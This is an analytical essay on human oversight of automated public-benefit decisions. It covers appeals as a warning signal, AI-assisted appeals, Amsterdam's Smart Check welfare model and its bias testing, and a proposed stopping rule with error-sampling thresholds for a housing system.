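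*Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which students received eight AI suggestions on their writing. One group of 64 had to briefly justify each acceptance or rejection, while another group of 65 only had to choose. The trial is close to what a ministry would want to test, but a student who accepts a poor suggestion harms only her own essay, and she has no claimants waiting for her decisions.

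To discourage stock phrases, a ministry could ask reviewers for a specific detail, such as which document settled the case. "March payslip shows regular pay" takes a few seconds to write, and an auditor can check whether the reviewer opened the payslip. The software could also request a reason for a random tenth of acceptances, after the reviewer has chosen, so she can't tell in advance which ones she will have to explain.

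### Appeals as correction and warning

Claimants find errors that reviewers miss. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in American public benefits, gives the example of a system that matches records across databases. A claimant will know immediately if a record belongs to someone else, but an official may have no reason to suspect it. The report recommends that agencies use information from appeals and customer service calls, and also consult claimants directly.

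An agency wastes most of this information if it uses an appeal only to correct one decision. Robodebt continued after tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging. To use appeals as a warning, an agency has to record why each one succeeded, which system and version produced the recommendation, and where the wrong data came from. It then has to show the pattern to staff with authority over the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that if a system regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should fix the system instead of leaving caseworkers to adjust decisions one at a time.

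They also recommend dashboards that show sudden changes, such as many notices about the same issue. They want senior staff to investigate a sudden drop in the override rate. Planted errors would help show whether reviewers have stopped reading.

Appeals are a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. People often lack a lawyer, can't understand the system they are challenging and struggle with formal hearings. The officer who hears the appeal may also defer to the algorithm, or have no other criteria left to judge by. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 300 people, 200 of whom have help from an advice centre. If 30% of those with help appeal and 5% of those without, the agency receives 60 appeals from people with help and 5 from people without. It might conclude that people without help have few problems, although they received a third of the wrong refusals.

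Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want claimants to have a role before anything goes wrong, to be paid for their time, and to have formal powers to obtain information from agencies and contractors. Their proposals draw on a workshop and experience of challenging these systems. They acknowledge that existing research doesn't show which oversight techniques work best in benefits agencies, so an agency that adopts their proposals should measure the results.

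### When claimants use AI to appeal

AI tools may be making appeals much easier. In *Flood warning*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece, the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an AI agent whether his council tax band was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but he thinks it would have gathered the evidence, written the appeal and submitted it for about 12p, with one click from him.

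Loosemore reports that benefit appeals to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. The figure comes from a dashboard by Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, that tracks increases that might be due to AI, which he calls "agentic flooding". The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Appeals would also have risen by 60% if refusals had risen by 60% and people had appealed the same share of them.

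The department could start by measuring the number of appeals per refusal. It could also ask people whether they had used an AI tool, and compare benefits for which such tools exist with similar benefits for which they don't. To judge whether the extra appeals are a problem, it would also need to know how many succeed. Suppose appeals rise from 1,000 to 1,600 and half still succeed. AI has then helped 300 more people correct a wrong decision. If the number of successful appeals stays at 500, officials have 600 more appeals to read and no more wrong decisions are corrected.

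Either way, the change would affect how well appeals work as a warning signal. An alarm based on the number of appeals might go off because a new app had become popular, so an agency should also track the share of decisions it reverses. It should be careful with similar letters too, because fifty appeals with the same argument might reveal a fault in the government's system or might all come from the same chatbot.

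### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most governments do, and then stopped using it. The model scored new welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did.

Amsterdam's welfare model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff could see how each characteristic contributed to a score. An application scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where an employee checked whether it needed investigation. A second employee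 then investigated, and a third, from another department, made the decision.

The city knew of two weaknesses in the training data. Officials had not always agreed on what made an application worth investigating. Also, more than half the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

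The city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
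| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, a model generally can't equalise all four at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag can harm an applicant even if she later gets her benefit.

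In a first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

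The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past files that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. They did the reverse for files that had not needed investigation. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined.

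### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the revised model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the tool's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction: women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

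Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which the city could have fixed easily. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the difference would be about 22%. Even a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The real counts may have been more conclusive, but a pilot of this size can't measure small differences between groups very precisely.

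The accounts also disagree about whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so no comparison was possible. Both could be right if employees handled every application but nobody screened them independently of the model. If so, the city would have lost the comparison that was useful in the first trial.

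The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by Deloitte.

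A page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a different account, in which the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. The press account is more convincing because Lighthouse Reports obtained and published results for each group. Those results are imperfect evidence, since the city ran the calculations itself and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier figures. After an update in September 2025, the official register entry still included the claim that the model could identify cases better than staff, although it also listed the model as out of use.

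Groot Wassink's decision was reasonable on this evidence. The city had promised a fairer and more selective process, and it could show neither after a live trial. But the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, before any live applicant was involved. The city also returned to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

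### What a stopping rule needs

Amsterdam knew in advance that it would judge Smart Check on bias and performance. A stopping rule is more specific because it states which result will pause or end the system and what will happen next. Anna's ministry could adopt the following rule for a housing system that makes 500 recommendations a day.

| Part | What the ministry decides in advance |
|---|---|
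| Measure | The number of wrong recommendations in a random weekly sample of 300, with separate samples for groups at risk |
| Threshold | 12 errors in one week, or written legal advice that the system may be unlawful |
| Decision-maker | The head of housing benefits, with a named deputy |
| Manual fallback | Officials decide possible refusals by hand |
| Repair | Staff reopen the refusals that the fault may have affected |

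The ministry should also send a random 5% of applications through a fully manual process. At 20 minutes each, these 25 cases a day would need little more than one official. They would preserve the comparison that Amsterdam apparently lost, and keep some staff in practice for when the system is off.

The threshold of 12 is based on a normal error rate of 2%, at which a sample of 300 recommendations usually contains about six errors. Chance alone will produce 12 or more errors in about one week in fifty, causing roughly one unnecessary pause a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, the sample has about an 80% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week and more than a 95% chance within two. With a threshold of nine, the ministry would nearly always notice the change in the first week, but would have about eight unnecessary pauses a year. The lower threshold makes sense if a wrong refusal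 could cost someone their home and officials can easily take over.

Checking 300 cases takes 30 hours a week, so the ministry could do this only for its more consequential systems. It also needs the legal trigger, because sampling can't find an error that the checkers share. Australian officials who believed that automatic cancellation was lawful would have marked those cancellations as correct.

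The decision-maker should not be someone whose reputation depends on the system. Smart Check's team wanted another year, as people who have worked hard on a project usually do. To prevent delays like Australia's ten months, the system could pause automatically when it reaches the threshold, unless the named official gives written reasons within a day for keeping it on. For high-impact systems in Canada, the authority that approved the launch could sensibly hold this power.

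The fallback works only if there are enough staff. If the system recommends 100 refusals a day, deciding them by hand at 20 minutes each takes about five officials. With only three, 37 cases a day would go undecided, and the backlog would reach 740 in four weeks. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when a lack of oversight delays decisions. Anna would then get her housing money while she waited. The ministry would have to say at the start whether it might reclaim the money, because having to repay it could leave her worse off.

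When one AI system is paused, other systems need instructions for handling the pause so that, for example, a fraud system doesn't treat a missing housing decision as a refusal.

The ministry should start by reopening the refusals made since the last acceptable sample. If that sample was ten working days ago, there are about 1,000 to reopen, which takes 100 hours at 6 minutes each. An acceptable sample can miss a fault, so the ministry should look further back if the fault is older. Staff should begin with people who may lose their homes, and should correct any record or fraud flag that the wrong refusal created elsewhere. They shouldn't wait for claimants to apply, because many will have assumed that the refusal was right.

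Before switching the system back on, the ministry can run it on new applications while officials continue to make the decisions. If reviewers recognise about half of all errors, finding none in 598 recommendations would suggest that fewer than 1% of the system's recommendations are wrong. At 500 a day, the system would produce that many in two days, but the ministry should wait until the test also includes enough applicants with irregular pay.
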